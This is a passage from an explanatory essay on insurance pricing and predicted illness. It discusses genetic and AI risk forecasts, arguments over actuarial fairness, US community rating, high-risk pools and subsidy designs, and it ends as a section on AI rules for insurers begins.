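Most of these laws assume that an insurer can tell genetic information from other medical information, but new forecasts combine the two. Dutch researchers are trying to predict when a carrier of the Huntington's mutation will fall ill, using the mutation, brain scans, proteins in the blood and a doctor's examination. Rensink and colleagues ask whether such a forecast still counts as genetic. If it doesn't, insurers could use it to learn what the law stops them from asking directly. But counting it as genetic might also protect scans and blood tests that insurers have always been able to request.

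Some forecasts, such as Delphi-2M's, use no genetic data. A law on genetic tests would not stop a life insurer from using a similar model on an applicant's medical records. Two people with the same predicted risk of heart disease could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the prediction came from their DNA or their doctor's notes. Rensink and colleagues doubt that this distinction still makes sense and want lawmakers to reconsider it.

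They also warn that insurers might assume the worst when a forecast is uncertain. The Huntington's test gives a clear answer, but a forecast might put the start of symptoms between the ages of 48 and 53, with 90% accuracy. A cautious insurer could then charge as if symptoms will begin at 48. Genetic forecasts are also likely to be less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans.

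### Deterred tests and lost cover

Supporters of bans argue that people will avoid useful tests, or refuse to join medical research, if they could lose their insurance because of the results. Avoiding a test does more harm when doctors could have acted on the result. Doctors can do little for Huntington's disease, and only 5–10% of people at risk take the test. Oster and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of a cure and the fear of living with a bad result, so banning insurers from using the results would probably change few people's decisions about testing.

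Inherited high cholesterol is different because treatment can prevent heart attacks, and someone who avoids the test for fear of losing life insurance may die as a result. Such mutations also threaten insurers less because they are rare and, as Azevedo and colleagues note, medical records or family history often reveal the risk anyway. The case for a ban is therefore strong for rare mutations whose effects doctors can treat, but weaker for polygenic scores if most people come to know theirs. Customers with good scores may then stop buying cover, which could raise the price beyond what those with bad scores can pay.

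There is little evidence on the harms or benefits of bans. Critical illness insurance has survived in the UK and Canada despite restrictions on genetic information, which suggests that the bans have done little damage so far, while few people know their scores. There is less evidence on whether bans lead more people to take tests. A ban can only reassure people who know that it protects them, and Rensink and colleagues report that many Dutch people at genetic risk fear that a bad result could stop them from getting a mortgage, even though this may not be true.

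## Is it fair to charge people for illness they are predicted to have?

In the 1970s and 1980s, women, gay people and disabled people in the United States challenged insurers that treated them as high risks or refused to cover them. Insurers' trade associations responded with advertisements arguing that fairness means each person should pay for himself, according to The American Prospect's *ad missions*. This principle is known as actuarial fairness. *A Mutual Aid Society?* (Jost, 2012) quotes the political scientist Deborah Stone's summary of it, "each person should pay for his own risk", which Stone contrasted with mutual aid when people are sick.

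### Paying for one's own risk

The AIDS epidemic prompted a fuller version of the argument. In a 1987 law review article, Clifford and Iuculano defended insurers' right to test applicants for HIV. They argued that insurers have a responsibility to match each premium to the customer's risk. An insurer that accepts a high-risk applicant at the standard price therefore wrongs its low-risk customers, who have to make up the difference. Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, sets out the premises this argument needs:

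1. All differences between individuals, including their chances of falling ill, are personal assets.
2. People are entitled to gain whatever advantage they can from their assets.
3. Social arrangements are just only if they respect that entitlement.
4. Healthy people are therefore entitled to an insurance market in which they can benefit from being healthy.

Suppose two people each earn $60,000 a year. One is healthy and has an expected medical cost of $2,000, while the other was born with a condition that raises it to $20,000. If each pays their own expected cost, the healthy person has $58,000 left and the other has $40,000. Neither caused the difference, but someone who accepts the premises must say that the healthy person is entitled to the extra $18,000 and that making both pay $11,000 would be unjust.

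Strict libertarians accept this result and regard ill health as unfortunate but not unfair. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly objected to taxing people for their talents, so the position is consistent. But it also rules out using taxes to pay for the second person's care. Anyone who supports tax-funded care has rejected the second premise in its general form.

Daniels points out that, outside insurance too, most societies reject the idea that people have a right to benefit from their individual differences. Employers may not favour people of one race or sex, even where customers would pay more if they did. People may profit from their talents, but governments tax some of that profit to help others. These examples show that a difference can be real and profitable without giving anyone a right to benefit from it, though they don't prove that good health is more like race than talent.

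Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, defends risk-based pricing but rejects the argument that low-risk customers are owed lower premiums. Pantin points out that businesses often charge a flat rate even though some customers cost more to serve, and that the customers who cost less have no general right to a discount. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* criticizes the main arguments on both sides and defends a more modest view, that insurers have a limited right to price on risk but no duty to do so. Daniels holds that even this right depends on whether the people insurers turn away can get care another way.

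### Which risk is a person's own?

Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, express actuarial fairness as an equation:

Dᵢ = E(Yᵢ) for every insured person i

Here D is the person's premium and E(Y) is their expected cost. Nobody can check this equation for an individual, because insurers see only actual claims, which depend partly on luck. They have to estimate the expected cost from the average claims of a group of similar people, and everyone belongs to many such groups.

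Suppose 58-year-olds cost insurers $9,000 a year on average. The average is $8,500 for the women among them, $16,000 for those with diabetes, and $11,000 for those whose diabetes is well controlled. A 58-year-old woman with well-controlled diabetes belongs to all four groups, and each average can be correct, so her "fair" premium depends on which variables the insurer chooses. More data would not remove the problem. As McFall (2019) notes in *Personalizing solidarity?*, risk can be calculated only for groups, so even a premium based on a fitness tracker would depend on what happened to other people with similar readings.

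A defender of actuarial fairness can reply that insurers should use the best available estimate of risk, which is how Wilkie describes private insurance. Daniels asks how much effort they must make to find it. If fairness requires insurers to discover every difference in risk, they must pay for research into new genetic tests. If it requires them to use all existing information, they must use every relevant test that doctors already have. In practice, insurers use information when it is profitable. A healthy person's supposed right to a lower premium then depends on whether a prediction model is profitable to run, which is a strange basis for a principle of justice.

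This objection matters most for people whose risk is hard to classify. It is little help to someone whose medicine costs $100,000 every year, because almost any group of people who take that medicine will have the same high average cost. The argument for helping that person has to give a reason for others to share the cost.

### Sharing luck, risk and income

Baumann and Loi use Lehtonen and Liukko's distinction between chance solidarity, risk solidarity and income solidarity. The first two were described earlier. Income solidarity makes richer people subsidise poorer ones.

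The table shows these applied to the pool of 1,000 people, 900 with an expected cost of $2,000 and 100 with an expected cost of $20,000. Half of each group is assumed to earn $30,000 and the other half $90,000.

| What members share | Healthy, earns $30,000 | Ill, earns $30,000 | Healthy, earns $90,000 | Ill, earns $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance and risk | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 |
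| Chance, risk and income | $1,900 | $1,900 | $5,700 | $5,700 |

Equal premiums can also be unfair. When premiums ignore income as well as health risk, a healthy person earning $30,000 pays $1,800 more than their expected cost, and some of that money helps ill people who earn three times as much. This is a good reason to link contributions to income, but not to charge ill people more.

Arguments for sharing risk usually start from people's need for care. Stone (2011), in *Protect the Sick*, observes that most other countries call health insurance "sickness insurance", and finds it perverse that American insurers try to avoid sick people. If health insurance is meant to get care to people who need it, a prediction that someone will become ill is a reason to include them.

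Daniels bases this idea on fair equality of opportunity, which he argues justice requires. Disease and disability reduce the opportunities that a person's talents would otherwise give them, and health care helps protect or restore those opportunities. A just system must therefore remove financial barriers to care, within the limits of its resources. On this view, charging the person born with a costly condition an extra $18,000 would add to a disadvantage that society has a duty to reduce.

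Insurers often reply that nobody can buy fire insurance once the fire engines are on their way. Daniels thinks this argument is persuasive only if health insurance exists to manage financial risk. A family whose home burns down has no general claim on its neighbours for a new one, but most people think a sick child has a claim to treatment.

The argument depends on the principle of fair opportunity, and Daniels accepts that some theories of justice don't include it. Under this argument, the duty falls on society as a whole, so an insurer that turns sick people away may only be responding to a badly designed system. Daniels does blame insurers that lobbied against reforming that system.

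The argument is also weaker outside health care. Life insurance pays survivors rather than treating illness, although someone who needs it to get a mortgage can lose an important opportunity without it. Pugh warns in *Genetic information, insurance, and a pluralistic approach to justice* that critics of the UK's code on genetic tests have relied on theories that would require sweeping changes to insurance.

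### Paying only for chosen risks

Another view, luck egalitarianism, is that inequalities are fair if they come from people's choices and unfair if they come from luck. On this view, someone born with a costly condition should pay no more than anyone else, but an insurer could fairly charge a skydiver extra.

Baumann and Loi point out that insurers can hold people responsible only for the risks they take, not for the outcomes. If drivers had to pay for every accident they caused, they would have no insurance. This principle can require others to subsidise people who bear risks they did not choose.

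Even when people can avoid a risk, as with smoking, it can be hard to say what they should pay for it. Suppose smoking adds $1,000 a year to the expected cost of most smokers and $6,000 to that of the fifth who carry a certain gene variant. An insurer using an accurate model would charge the carriers $5,000 more than other smokers, although both groups made the same choice. If people should pay only for their choices, every smoker should arguably pay the average added cost of $2,000. Someone could reply that the carriers should pay the whole $6,000 because they would have avoided it by not smoking. Medical data can't settle this disagreement. The answer might also change if a carrier had learned about the variant and kept smoking.

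Diet is harder to judge because a person's weight can depend on genes, income, childhood habits and the side effects of medicines, as well as on what they choose to eat. A model could predict the cost of someone's type 2 diabetes from their weight and prescriptions without any information about how easily they could have prevented it. Predicting costs more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily help insurers judge how responsible a person is for them.

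Daniels notes that class, education and culture strongly influence risky behaviour. People also apply responsibility selectively, and rarely ask those who play dangerous sports to pay more for health care. Many people who had AIDS in 1990 had caught HIV before anyone could have told them their behaviour was risky, but the public still divided patients into innocent victims and people to blame. Daniels suspects that prejudice explained much of this.

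Daniels opposes penalties for unhealthy behaviour but is open to incentives. A discount for people who stop smoking can be worthwhile if it works, whether or not smokers are to blame for smoking. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) raises a related concern that people with subsidised disaster insurance may do less to protect themselves. This argument supports charging for risks that people can reduce, but it gives no reason to charge someone more for an inherited mutation.

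### Choosing rules without knowing one's health

John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they knew nothing about their own traits, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. Nobody could then design rules to suit themselves, and everyone would have to consider that they might be among the worst off. Rawls at first assumed that everyone was healthy, and Daniels extended the theory to illness.

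Ronald Dworkin (1993) applied a similar idea to insurance in *Justice in the Distribution of Health Care*. He imagines a market in which wealth is fairly distributed, people know what treatments cost and achieve, and nobody, including insurers, knows who is more likely to fall ill. He argues that society should provide the care people would buy for themselves in that market. Bertram (2004) explains in *Justice in health care* that this market is a thought experiment, not a proposal for how real health care should work.

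People behind the veil are in the same position as the young adults described earlier, who would all choose to share a premium of $3,800 because none of them knows yet who will become ill. In effect, they would be insuring themselves against being a high risk.

Dworkin's test also limits the costs people must share. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and treatment costs $1 million a year, covering it would cost each person $100 a year. Most people would probably pay that for a treatment that gave patients decades of good health, but fewer would pay it for one that added a few days of life. Dworkin thought that treating health care as the most important good gave no satisfactory answer to how much society should spend on it. The test needs adjusting for societies where injustice has made people ill, and *Dworkin's prudent insurance ideal* proposes a revision.

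The imagined agreement is meant to find terms that favour nobody. A healthy 30-year-old with a good forecast might object that they never agreed to those terms, but they are poorly placed to judge them because they already know which rule benefits them. The philosopher David Gauthier instead imagined people bargaining with full knowledge of their advantages, in which case healthy people would insist on keeping theirs. Daniels rejects this approach because it builds the original inequality into the result without justifying it.

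People have traditionally bought insurance without knowing much about their future health. Kozman and Jotterand (2026), in *The dis-economy of precision medicine*, argue that genetic tests and AI are removing this shared ignorance. In their view, it helps sustain the transfer from low-risk to high-risk people, and insurance remains ethically and politically defensible because future illness is only partly knowable. They are probably right about the politics, since people more readily support sharing costs when they might need help themselves. The ethical claim is less convincing, because people who receive a good forecast learn something about their own interests but gain no new reason to think that others deserve a bad one. A society whose members know their risks can still require them by law to share the costs of illness.

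### Predictions in public health systems

Kozman and Jotterand add that patients can miss out on treatment even in public systems that charge nobody for being at high risk. Patients need a test, someone to interpret it, a referral and a treatment that the system pays for. Someone who lacks any of these may go untreated, although nobody has refused to insure them.

The rules for approving treatments can have a similar effect. Suppose a drug costs $40,000 and gives patients an average of one extra year of healthy life. A public system pays up to $50,000 for each such year, so everyone with the disease gets the drug. A new test then shows that half the patients gain 18 months and the other half gain six. The cost per healthy year is about $26,700 for the first half and $80,000 for the second, so the system may stop giving the drug to the second half, even though they still have insurance and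 pay the same contributions.

This is easier to defend than charging sick people more, because the money may do more good for other patients. But it can be hard on people with rare conditions. If a test costs $500 and one patient in 100 qualifies for treatment, the system spends $50,000 on tests to find each eligible patient. If one in 1,000 qualifies, it spends $500,000. Kozman and Jotterand call such costs "segmentation diseconomies". Their argument is mainly conceptual and does not show how many patients have lost treatment this way. They don't oppose more precise medicine, which can also spare patients useless or harmful treatment.

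### An egalitarian case for risk-based prices

Pantin argues that people who care about equality should support risk-based pricing. Pantin compares what people gain from insurance, measured as the most they would pay for it minus its price. In Pantin's example, Charles has a genetic disease and David is healthier, and each would pay 25% more than his expected cost to avoid uncertainty.

| | Charles | David |
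|---|---|---|
| Expected medical cost | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most he would pay for insurance | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected cost | $1,250 | $875 |

The total gain is $2,125 under both pricing rules, but risk-based prices divide it more equally. Pantin argues that neither man has a better claim to the gain, because insurance works only when people pool their risks. In experiments where two people must agree on how to divide a sum of money, Americans tend to choose an equal split and often reject offers they consider unfair.

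This argument avoids several weaknesses of the older ones. It doesn't depend on whether David deserves his good health or Charles could have avoided his disease. It also supports precise pricing, whereas the need to prevent adverse selection supports only enough classification to keep healthy people from leaving. Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles help, but thinks it should usually come from taxes, so that the whole population bears the cost instead of whoever happens to share an insurance pool with him.

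One reply is that someone who cares about equality may care more about how well off people end up than about how much each gains from insurance. Pantin deliberately considers only how to divide those gains. Charles gains more from the shared price because he would be worse off without insurance. If the two men have equal incomes, the shared price leaves them with the same amount of money and the same protection, while risk-based prices leave Charles with $1,500 less.

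The claim about equal gains can also fail for people who are almost certain to need care. Suppose two people each have $100,000, one with a 60% chance of losing it all and the other with a 95% chance. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, as in the earlier example, the first would pay up to $84,000 for full cover and the second up to $99,750. A shared price of $77,500 gives them gains of $6,500 and $22,250, a difference of $15,750. Risk-based prices of $60,000 and $95,000 give them gains of $24,000 and $4,750, a difference of $19,250, because someone whose illness is nearly certain gains little from cover at its full expected cost. Pantin's proof shows that risk-based prices reduce the higher-risk person's advantage, but here they reduce it so much that the lower-risk person ends up with a larger advantage than the higher-risk person had under the shared price.

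Using taxes instead of shared premiums is also difficult in practice. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham, whose work Pantin discusses, note that a government would have to identify people with costly genes and decide how much to pay each of them. A shared premium transfers roughly the right amount automatically, but it can drive healthy people out of the pool, and the government may have to make insurance compulsory to keep them in. Pantin objects that compulsion undermines the voluntary nature of markets.

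Pantin concedes that charging people more for their race, sex or genes would feel cruel, and that the case against risk-based pricing is strong if regulating private insurance is the only feasible way to guarantee basic care. Much therefore depends, for a person born with a $20,000 condition, on whether a government that allows a $20,000 premium also pays most of it.

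## Which insurance rules keep high-need patients in affordable cover?

In the pool of 1,000, a high-need member has an expected cost of $20,000 but pays only $3,800 if everyone pays the same premium. Under community rating, healthy members pay the other $16,200 through their premiums, while under other rules taxpayers pay some or all of it. The table compares the options, assuming as before that people will pay up to $1,500 more than their expected cost, which means up to $3,500 for each of the 900 healthy members.

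| Rule | Each healthy member pays | Each high-need member pays | Public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums based on health | $2,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Community rating and guaranteed issue, voluntary cover | Uninsured | $20,000 | None |
| Same rules, plus a duty to insure | $3,800 | $3,800 | None |
| Same rules, plus subsidies that cap premiums at $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1.3 million |
| Same rules, plus reinsurance of large claims | $2,432 | $2,432 | $1.37 million |
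| Separate high-risk pool, premiums capped at twice the standard rate | $2,000 | $4,000 | $1.6 million |
| Tax-funded cover | No premium | No premium | $3.8 million |

The reinsurance row uses New Jersey's 2019 terms, under which a public fund paid 60% of a person's claims between $40,000 and $215,000. On those terms, the fund pays $36,000 towards each of the pool's 38 expected bills of $100,000. The table leaves out the taxes that fund public spending.

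### Community rating on its own

Before the national reform of 2014, states including Kentucky, Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Vermont and Washington tried guaranteed issue and community rating. Consultants at Milliman reviewed these eight states for AHIP, the health insurers' trade association. They concluded that the rules tended to raise costs and reduce access to cover, mainly by increasing premiums for young and healthy people (ThinkAdvisor, *Milliman Analyzes Effects of Coverage Access Initiatives*, 2007). An updated study attributed these problems to the lack of a requirement to buy insurance (AHIP, *States' Guaranteed Issue and Community Rating Reforms without a Mandate Failed*, 2012). Insurers had an interest in that conclusion because such a requirement brings them customers.

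From August 1993, New Jersey required guaranteed issue and pure community rating for individual cover, but did not require anyone to buy it. In *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey*, Monheit, Cantor and colleagues (2004) found that enrolment fell from a peak of 186,130 at the end of 1995 to 84,968 at the end of 2001, while premiums doubled or tripled. The most generous standard plan they tracked cost $4,245 a year in 1996 and $10,231 in 2000. The share of new adult members aged 45 to 64 rose from 45% in 1996 to 66% in 2002.

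This looks like a death spiral, but Monheit and colleagues stop short of blaming community rating, because other things changed too. The state stopped admitting new members to a subsidy scheme for low-income people just as enrolment peaked. It also reimbursed insurers for some of their losses, which encouraged small companies to attract customers with very low prices. These companies lost more than they expected and then raised their prices, in one case by 415% in two years. Eight of them accounted for about half of the fall in enrolment up to 1998.

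Those explanations are less convincing for later years. The state tightened the reimbursement rule in 1998, but enrolment kept falling by about 3% a quarter. Between 1996 and 2000 it fell by 41%, compared with 4% for individual cover nationally. Healthy people probably had a better alternative in cover through work, which became available to more residents as employment grew. A single person's own contribution to work cover averaged $486 in 2000. The cheapest individual plan the researchers tracked cost $3,797.

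New Jersey then gave people another way to leave the comprehensive plans. From 2003, insurers had to offer a "basic and essential" plan that paid for hospital care but covered only $700 of doctor visits and $500 of outpatient tests. Its premium could vary with age, sex and location. Cantor, Koller and colleagues (2020), in *Envisioning Repeal of the Affordable Care Act*, report that the plan was very popular, while comprehensive plans kept losing members and their premiums rose sharply. This is the separation that Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts. Patients who needed regular specialist visits could not manage with $700 of cover, so they had to stay in the plans that healthy people were leaving.

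New York limited differences in premiums more strictly than many states. Hall, in a study of the state's reform, describes rules that let premiums vary only with location, family size and plan design. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, cite research that found no significant fall in the share of New Yorkers with insurance, but a significant shift towards less generous cover. That shift matters most to people who use a lot of care, and a count of insured people would miss it.

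A Wake Forest University study of seven states found that guaranteed issue, community rating and similar reforms largely succeeded in spreading risk among employers with up to 50 workers, and that the notable problems were in the individual market, according to Relias Media's *Insurance reforms succeed without rocking markets, says analysis of initiatives*. The study predates the widespread use of level-funded plans among small firms.

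### Fines and subsidies

The Affordable Care Act combined community rating with a fine for going without insurance and subsidies for people who bought it. In the pool of 1,000, the 900 healthy members value cover at $3,500 and face a premium of $3,800, so a fine above $300 would keep them in. If they valued it at only $2,500, the fine would have to exceed $1,300. The economist Martin Feldstein argued that the actual fine was too small to keep healthy people from leaving.

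Requiring people to buy insurance costs the government little, but it makes healthy people subsidize sicker ones whether or not they can afford to. Government subsidies ease that problem. The American version limits what a household pays for a standard plan to a share of its income, and the government pays the rest. Premium increases therefore fall mainly on the government. If half of the 900 left the pool, the premium would rise to $5,273. With a cap of $2,500, those who stayed would still pay $2,500, but the subsidy for each of them would rise from $1,300 to $2,773.

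Subsidies similarly limited premium increases in 2016. Premiums in federally run marketplaces rose, but the 85% of members who received subsidies paid 4% more on average, about half the increase before subsidies, according to a government study that Cantor and colleagues cite.

Congress abolished the fine for going uninsured from 2019. Milliman expected this to leave a less healthy group of people in the market and raise premiums. But the individual market later grew from 13.7 million people in 2020 to 23.6 million in 2024, according to Milliman's *Benchmarking state insurance marketplace and Medicaid enrollment changes* (2025). The growth came partly from more generous subsidies, which Congress introduced in 2021, and partly from many people losing Medicaid after a pandemic-era protection ended. It shows that a community-rated market can expand without a national fine if most buyers pay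 much less than the full premium.

The enhanced subsidies lapsed at the end of 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *New CBO Report Shows Health Price Spikes, Coverage Loss Will Worsen* reports that CBO had estimated this would raise premiums by 7.6%. New Jersey has required residents to have insurance or pay a fine since 2019, but ACA Signups' *New Jersey* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of the state's 2026 marketplace enrollees had dropped their cover by mid-April. A fine evidently does not keep everyone insured when the price they pay jumps. High-need patients who earn too much for a subsidy cannot be charged more because of their health, but they pay the full community-rated premium, including any increase caused by healthy people leaving.

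### Paying part of the largest bills

Reinsurance lowers premiums for everyone in a pool by paying part of the most expensive claims. New Jersey designed its scheme to make premiums 15% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gov. Murphy Announces Impact of New Jersey Actions to Stabilize Health Insurance*. For a patient with $215,000 of claims, the scheme would pay the insurer $105,000. Because it pays after the bills arrive, nobody has to predict which patients will be expensive, and claims for rare diseases count the same as claims for common ones.

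Most of the savings go to people who buy cover without a subsidy. Subsidised buyers pay about the same because their payments depend on income, so the lower premium saves the federal government money instead. Under a waiver, the federal government passes money on to New Jersey to help pay for the scheme. The state also uses its fines on uninsured people, so some people who leave the pool still help to cover its costs.

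Reinsurance, like any reimbursement of actual costs, gives an insurer less reason to control spending. Unless risk adjustment makes up the difference, the insurer also has some incentive to avoid costly patients, because it still pays $110,000 of the $215,000 in claims.

### Separate pools for people who are ill

A high-risk pool, by contrast, lets private insurers price cover on health and refuse whom they like, while the state insures the people they turn away. Healthy people get low premiums, and taxpayers or insurers pay most of the pool's losses. With enough funding, this could work about as well for the 100 high-need members as community rating, since they would pay $4,000 instead of $3,800.

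Minnesota and Connecticut opened the first high-risk pools in 1976, and 35 states eventually had one. KFF's *High-Risk Pools For Uninsurable Individuals* (2016) reports that most states capped premiums at 150% to 200% of the standard rate. Nearly all the pools excluded a new member's existing illness, usually for six to 12 months, and 33 capped lifetime payments per person, mostly at between $1 million and $2 million. California also had a yearly limit of $75,000, which a patient whose medicine cost $100,000 a year would have reached in nine months. Protect Our Care, an advocacy group, quotes an account of the long waiting lists that formed after California capped enrolment.

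State high-risk pools reached few of the people who needed them. They had 199,418 members in 2008, while nearly 4 million more people were potentially eligible because they were uninsured and had a medical condition, according to GAO's *Enrollment, Benefits, Funding, and Other Characteristics of State High-Risk Health Insurance Pools* (2009). By 2011, the pools had 226,615 members and lost $1.2 billion a year, or $5,510 per member, despite high premiums and exclusions. At that rate, covering another 4 million people would have cost about $22 billion a year. Federal grants were small and irregular. Congress provided $80 million in each of 2003 and 2004, and the next grants came in 2006 and 2008.

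A temporary federal pool offered better terms from 2010. It charged the standard premium and covered existing illnesses at once, but accepted only people who had been uninsured for at least six months. Many needed urgent treatment when they joined. Claims averaged $32,108 per member in 2012, compared with $12,471 in the state pools. Congress had set aside $5 billion to last until 2014, and the pool stopped accepting new members in March 2013 so that the money would last for the 115,000 it already had.

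KFF, commenting recently on proposals to revive high-risk pools, says they could in theory protect people with existing conditions, but only with enough government funding, "which they've never had." Revived pools would also have to be much larger. A quarter of individual-market members have diagnoses or prescriptions that mark them as potentially costly, which would be nearly six million people at 2024 enrolment. Better prediction could increase that number by helping insurers find more people to refuse. Hempstead and Cohen argue that only healthy people without subsidies would gain.

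A shared premium is harder for lawmakers to undo than a separate high-risk pool. They can close a pool to new members by leaving its budget unchanged, but they have to change the law to let ordinary insurers refuse sick people again.

### When fewer policies cover more losses

Critics of community rating often count how many people stop buying insurance. The actuary Guy Thomas proposes a different test, called loss coverage:

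loss coverage = expected losses of insured people / expected losses of the whole population

Suppose 800 people have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and 200 people have a 4% chance of the same loss. Expected losses are eight in each group and 16 in total. If insurers charge each group its own expected cost, half of each group buys cover. The table compares this with two possible results of requiring a single price.

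| Pricing rule | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Premium | Expected losses insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 400 | 100 | $1,000 or $4,000 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| One price, moderate selection | 300 | 150 | $2,000 | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| One price, severe selection | 200 | 125 | $2,154 | 7 of 16 (44%) |

With moderate selection, 50 fewer people have insurance, but insurers pay for more losses. The 50 extra high-risk buyers add two expected losses, while the 100 low-risk people who leave remove only one. In the last row, so many low-risk people leave that the losses added by the extra high-risk buyers no longer offset the losses removed.

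The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure this by elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. *Why Insurers Are Wrong about Adverse Selection* (Thomas, 2018) lists published estimates of 0 to 0.2 for American health insurance, 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian health insurance and 0.4 to 0.66 for American term life insurance. A single price tends to raise loss coverage when elasticities are below 1 and high-risk people respond more strongly than low-risk people. In the last row of the table, the implied elasticities are both below 1, but loss coverage falls because low-risk people respond more strongly (about 0.9, against 0.4 for high-risk people).

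In the pool of 1,000, the 100 high-need members account for $2 million of the $3.8 million in expected claims. If separate prices keep all 900 healthy members insured but half of the high-need members cannot afford their $20,000 premium, loss coverage is 74%. If a single price keeps all the high-need members but drives away half of the healthy ones, loss coverage is 76%. By this measure, losing 450 healthy members does slightly less harm than losing 50 high-need ones.

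In a *Book Review* (2018), the economist Michael Hoy supports Thomas's policy conclusions but defends the economic models that Thomas criticises. Hoy thinks a single price is likely to raise loss coverage when high-risk people are few or not much riskier than others, as with bans on using genetic tests for life insurance. He also worries that economists apply Rothschild and Stiglitz's model to such bans, because its main prediction holds only if there are enough high-risk people.

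Loss coverage can be used to rebut the claim that adverse selection always harms society, but it cannot show whether high-need patients can afford their cover, because it ignores the price. A patient who pays a $100,000 premium for $100,000 of medicine counts as fully insured.

### The efficiency case against bans

Most economists judge a ban on risk classification by whether another policy could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Dionne and Rothschild show that the answer depends on what else the law requires. If everyone must buy the same full cover, a ban only moves money from low-risk to high-risk people, and no other policy could help some people without hurting others. If people may go without cover, a ban can drive low-risk people out of the market while high-risk people pay as much as they would without the ban.

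When insurers can also vary the amount of cover, healthy people may choose limited plans to avoid sharing costs with sick people. The economists Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow showed that a tax and a subsidy could then do better than a ban on pricing by health. Suppose that under a ban, the 100 pay $16,400 each for full cover, while the 900 buy a limited plan and $400 of each of their premiums helps to cover the 100. The government could instead let insurers price on health, tax each low-risk policy by $400, and put $3,600 towards each high-risk policy. The 100 would still pay $16,400, but the 900 could now buy full cover for its expected cost plus the $400 tax, because insurers would no longer need a limited plan to separate the groups.

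Casey Rothschild proposed another way to keep the cross-subsidy. Everyone would have to buy partial cover at a shared price, and private insurers could price the rest on health. If the compulsory part covered half of each bill, everyone would pay $1,900 for it. Healthy members would pay another $1,000 for the rest, and high-need members another $10,000. High-need members would pay $11,900 in total, and a small compulsory part would protect them only a little.

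These arguments show that a better policy than a ban exists, but lifting a ban without the tax or the compulsory cover raises the price for the sick. Dionne and Rothschild accept that someone who cares about how costs are shared could reasonably prefer a ban to an unregulated market. They also warn that the government may not know how much cover to make compulsory, especially when methods of classifying risk are changing quickly. Their example is genetic testing, but the warning applies equally to new claims models.

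### Paying through taxes

Tax-funded cover extends the compulsory part to the whole bill. High-need patients pay no premium, and healthy people pay according to their income or spending. In the pool of 1,000, public spending rises to $3.8 million, although the total cost of care need not change.

The main advantage of tax-funded cover over a shared premium is that healthy people keep contributing even if they buy private insurance, so cheaper private cover does not take money away from sick people. But governments have to raise much more in taxes, and a tight budget can leave fully insured patients waiting for treatment.

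### Closing the exits, or charging for them

A community-rated pool loses part of its cross-subsidy whenever a healthy member leaves, but a charge on leaving could replace it. If 450 healthy members left the pool of 1,000 and each paid the pool $1,800, it would receive $810,000, and the premium would stay at $3,800 instead of rising to $5,273. Those members would then save nothing by buying cover elsewhere for $2,000. The right charge depends on a person's health, since someone with an expected cost of $1,000 would save $2,800 by leaving, before any charge. Extending risk adjustment to insurance sold outside the pool would be one way to set the charge.

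Community rating could cause a similar problem in Medigap. *Medicare Supplement Report to the Legislature* (Rhode Island Office of the Health Insurance Commissioner, 2025) estimates that it could raise premiums by up to 36% for the youngest members and lower them by up to 15% for the oldest. The report warns that younger people may then choose Medicare Advantage or a less generous Medigap policy, which would push premiums up. That could reduce the oldest members' savings.

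For small employers, the main way out of the shared insurance pool is the level-funded plan, which depends on stop-loss insurance. *Health Care Costs for Small Employers* (Corlette, 2026) assesses ways to make cover more affordable. One option, BenefitsPRO reports, is to ban the sale of stop-loss cover to employers below a certain size. North Carolina bars insurers from selling it to employers with fewer than 26 workers, and from offering policies that start paying before one person's claims reach $20,000. At the insurance regulators' meeting in August 2025, a brokers' representative instead proposed clearer contracts and more disclosure, according to *NAIC meeting warns* (Rupe, 2025). That would help employers understand what they are buying, but a firm with healthy workers would still save money by leaving the pool.

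In Milliman's simulation for Louisiana, ten years of firms leaving the pool made it 15% to 52% more expensive. An effective ban would largely prevent that increase, but the firms that had left would pay more, and Corlette warns that some might stop offering insurance. Insurers and brokers would probably oppose a ban because they would lose a profitable business.

H.R. 2528 would make it easier to leave the community-rated individual and small-employer markets by letting self-employed people and unrelated employers form association health plans. CBO's *H.R. 2528, Association Health Plans Act* (2026) estimates that about 155,000 of the people who would join each year would otherwise be uninsured. The rest would come from the community-rated markets, where premiums would rise only slightly, partly because those markets cover more than 30 million people. The bill would add $4.4 billion to federal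 deficits by 2036, or about $2,800 a year for each newly insured person, mainly through tax deductions for people who join and larger subsidies for those who stay in the community-rated markets.

A broader Republican bill, H.R. 6703, would also loosen the rules for association plans. It would reimburse insurers for the discounts on deductibles and other charges that they must give people with low incomes, which insurers now fund by raising premiums. CBO expects the bill to cut standard premiums by 11% before subsidies and reduce the deficit by $35.6 billion by 2035, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Republican health care plan would reduce premiums by 11%, CBO says*. It also expects about 300,000 more people to be uninsured each year. Subsidies shrink when standard premiums fall, so many people would not get the full 11% saving.

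The same bill says that stop-loss cover is not health insurance, and would override state laws that prohibit such cover. Few states have these laws, so the override would affect few people at first. But it could prevent other states from adopting the ban that Corlette suggests.

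## What do AI rules require of insurers that price on predicted risk?

Suppose an insurer's model accurately predicts that one of the 100 high-need members of the pool will cost $20,000 next year. The insurer can explain the prediction, and the model works equally well for men and women and for every ethnic group. Most rules on insurers' use of AI would let the insurer charge this member $20,000. Lawmakers aimed those rules at bias, opacity and careless management, but this member's price is high because the prediction is accurate.

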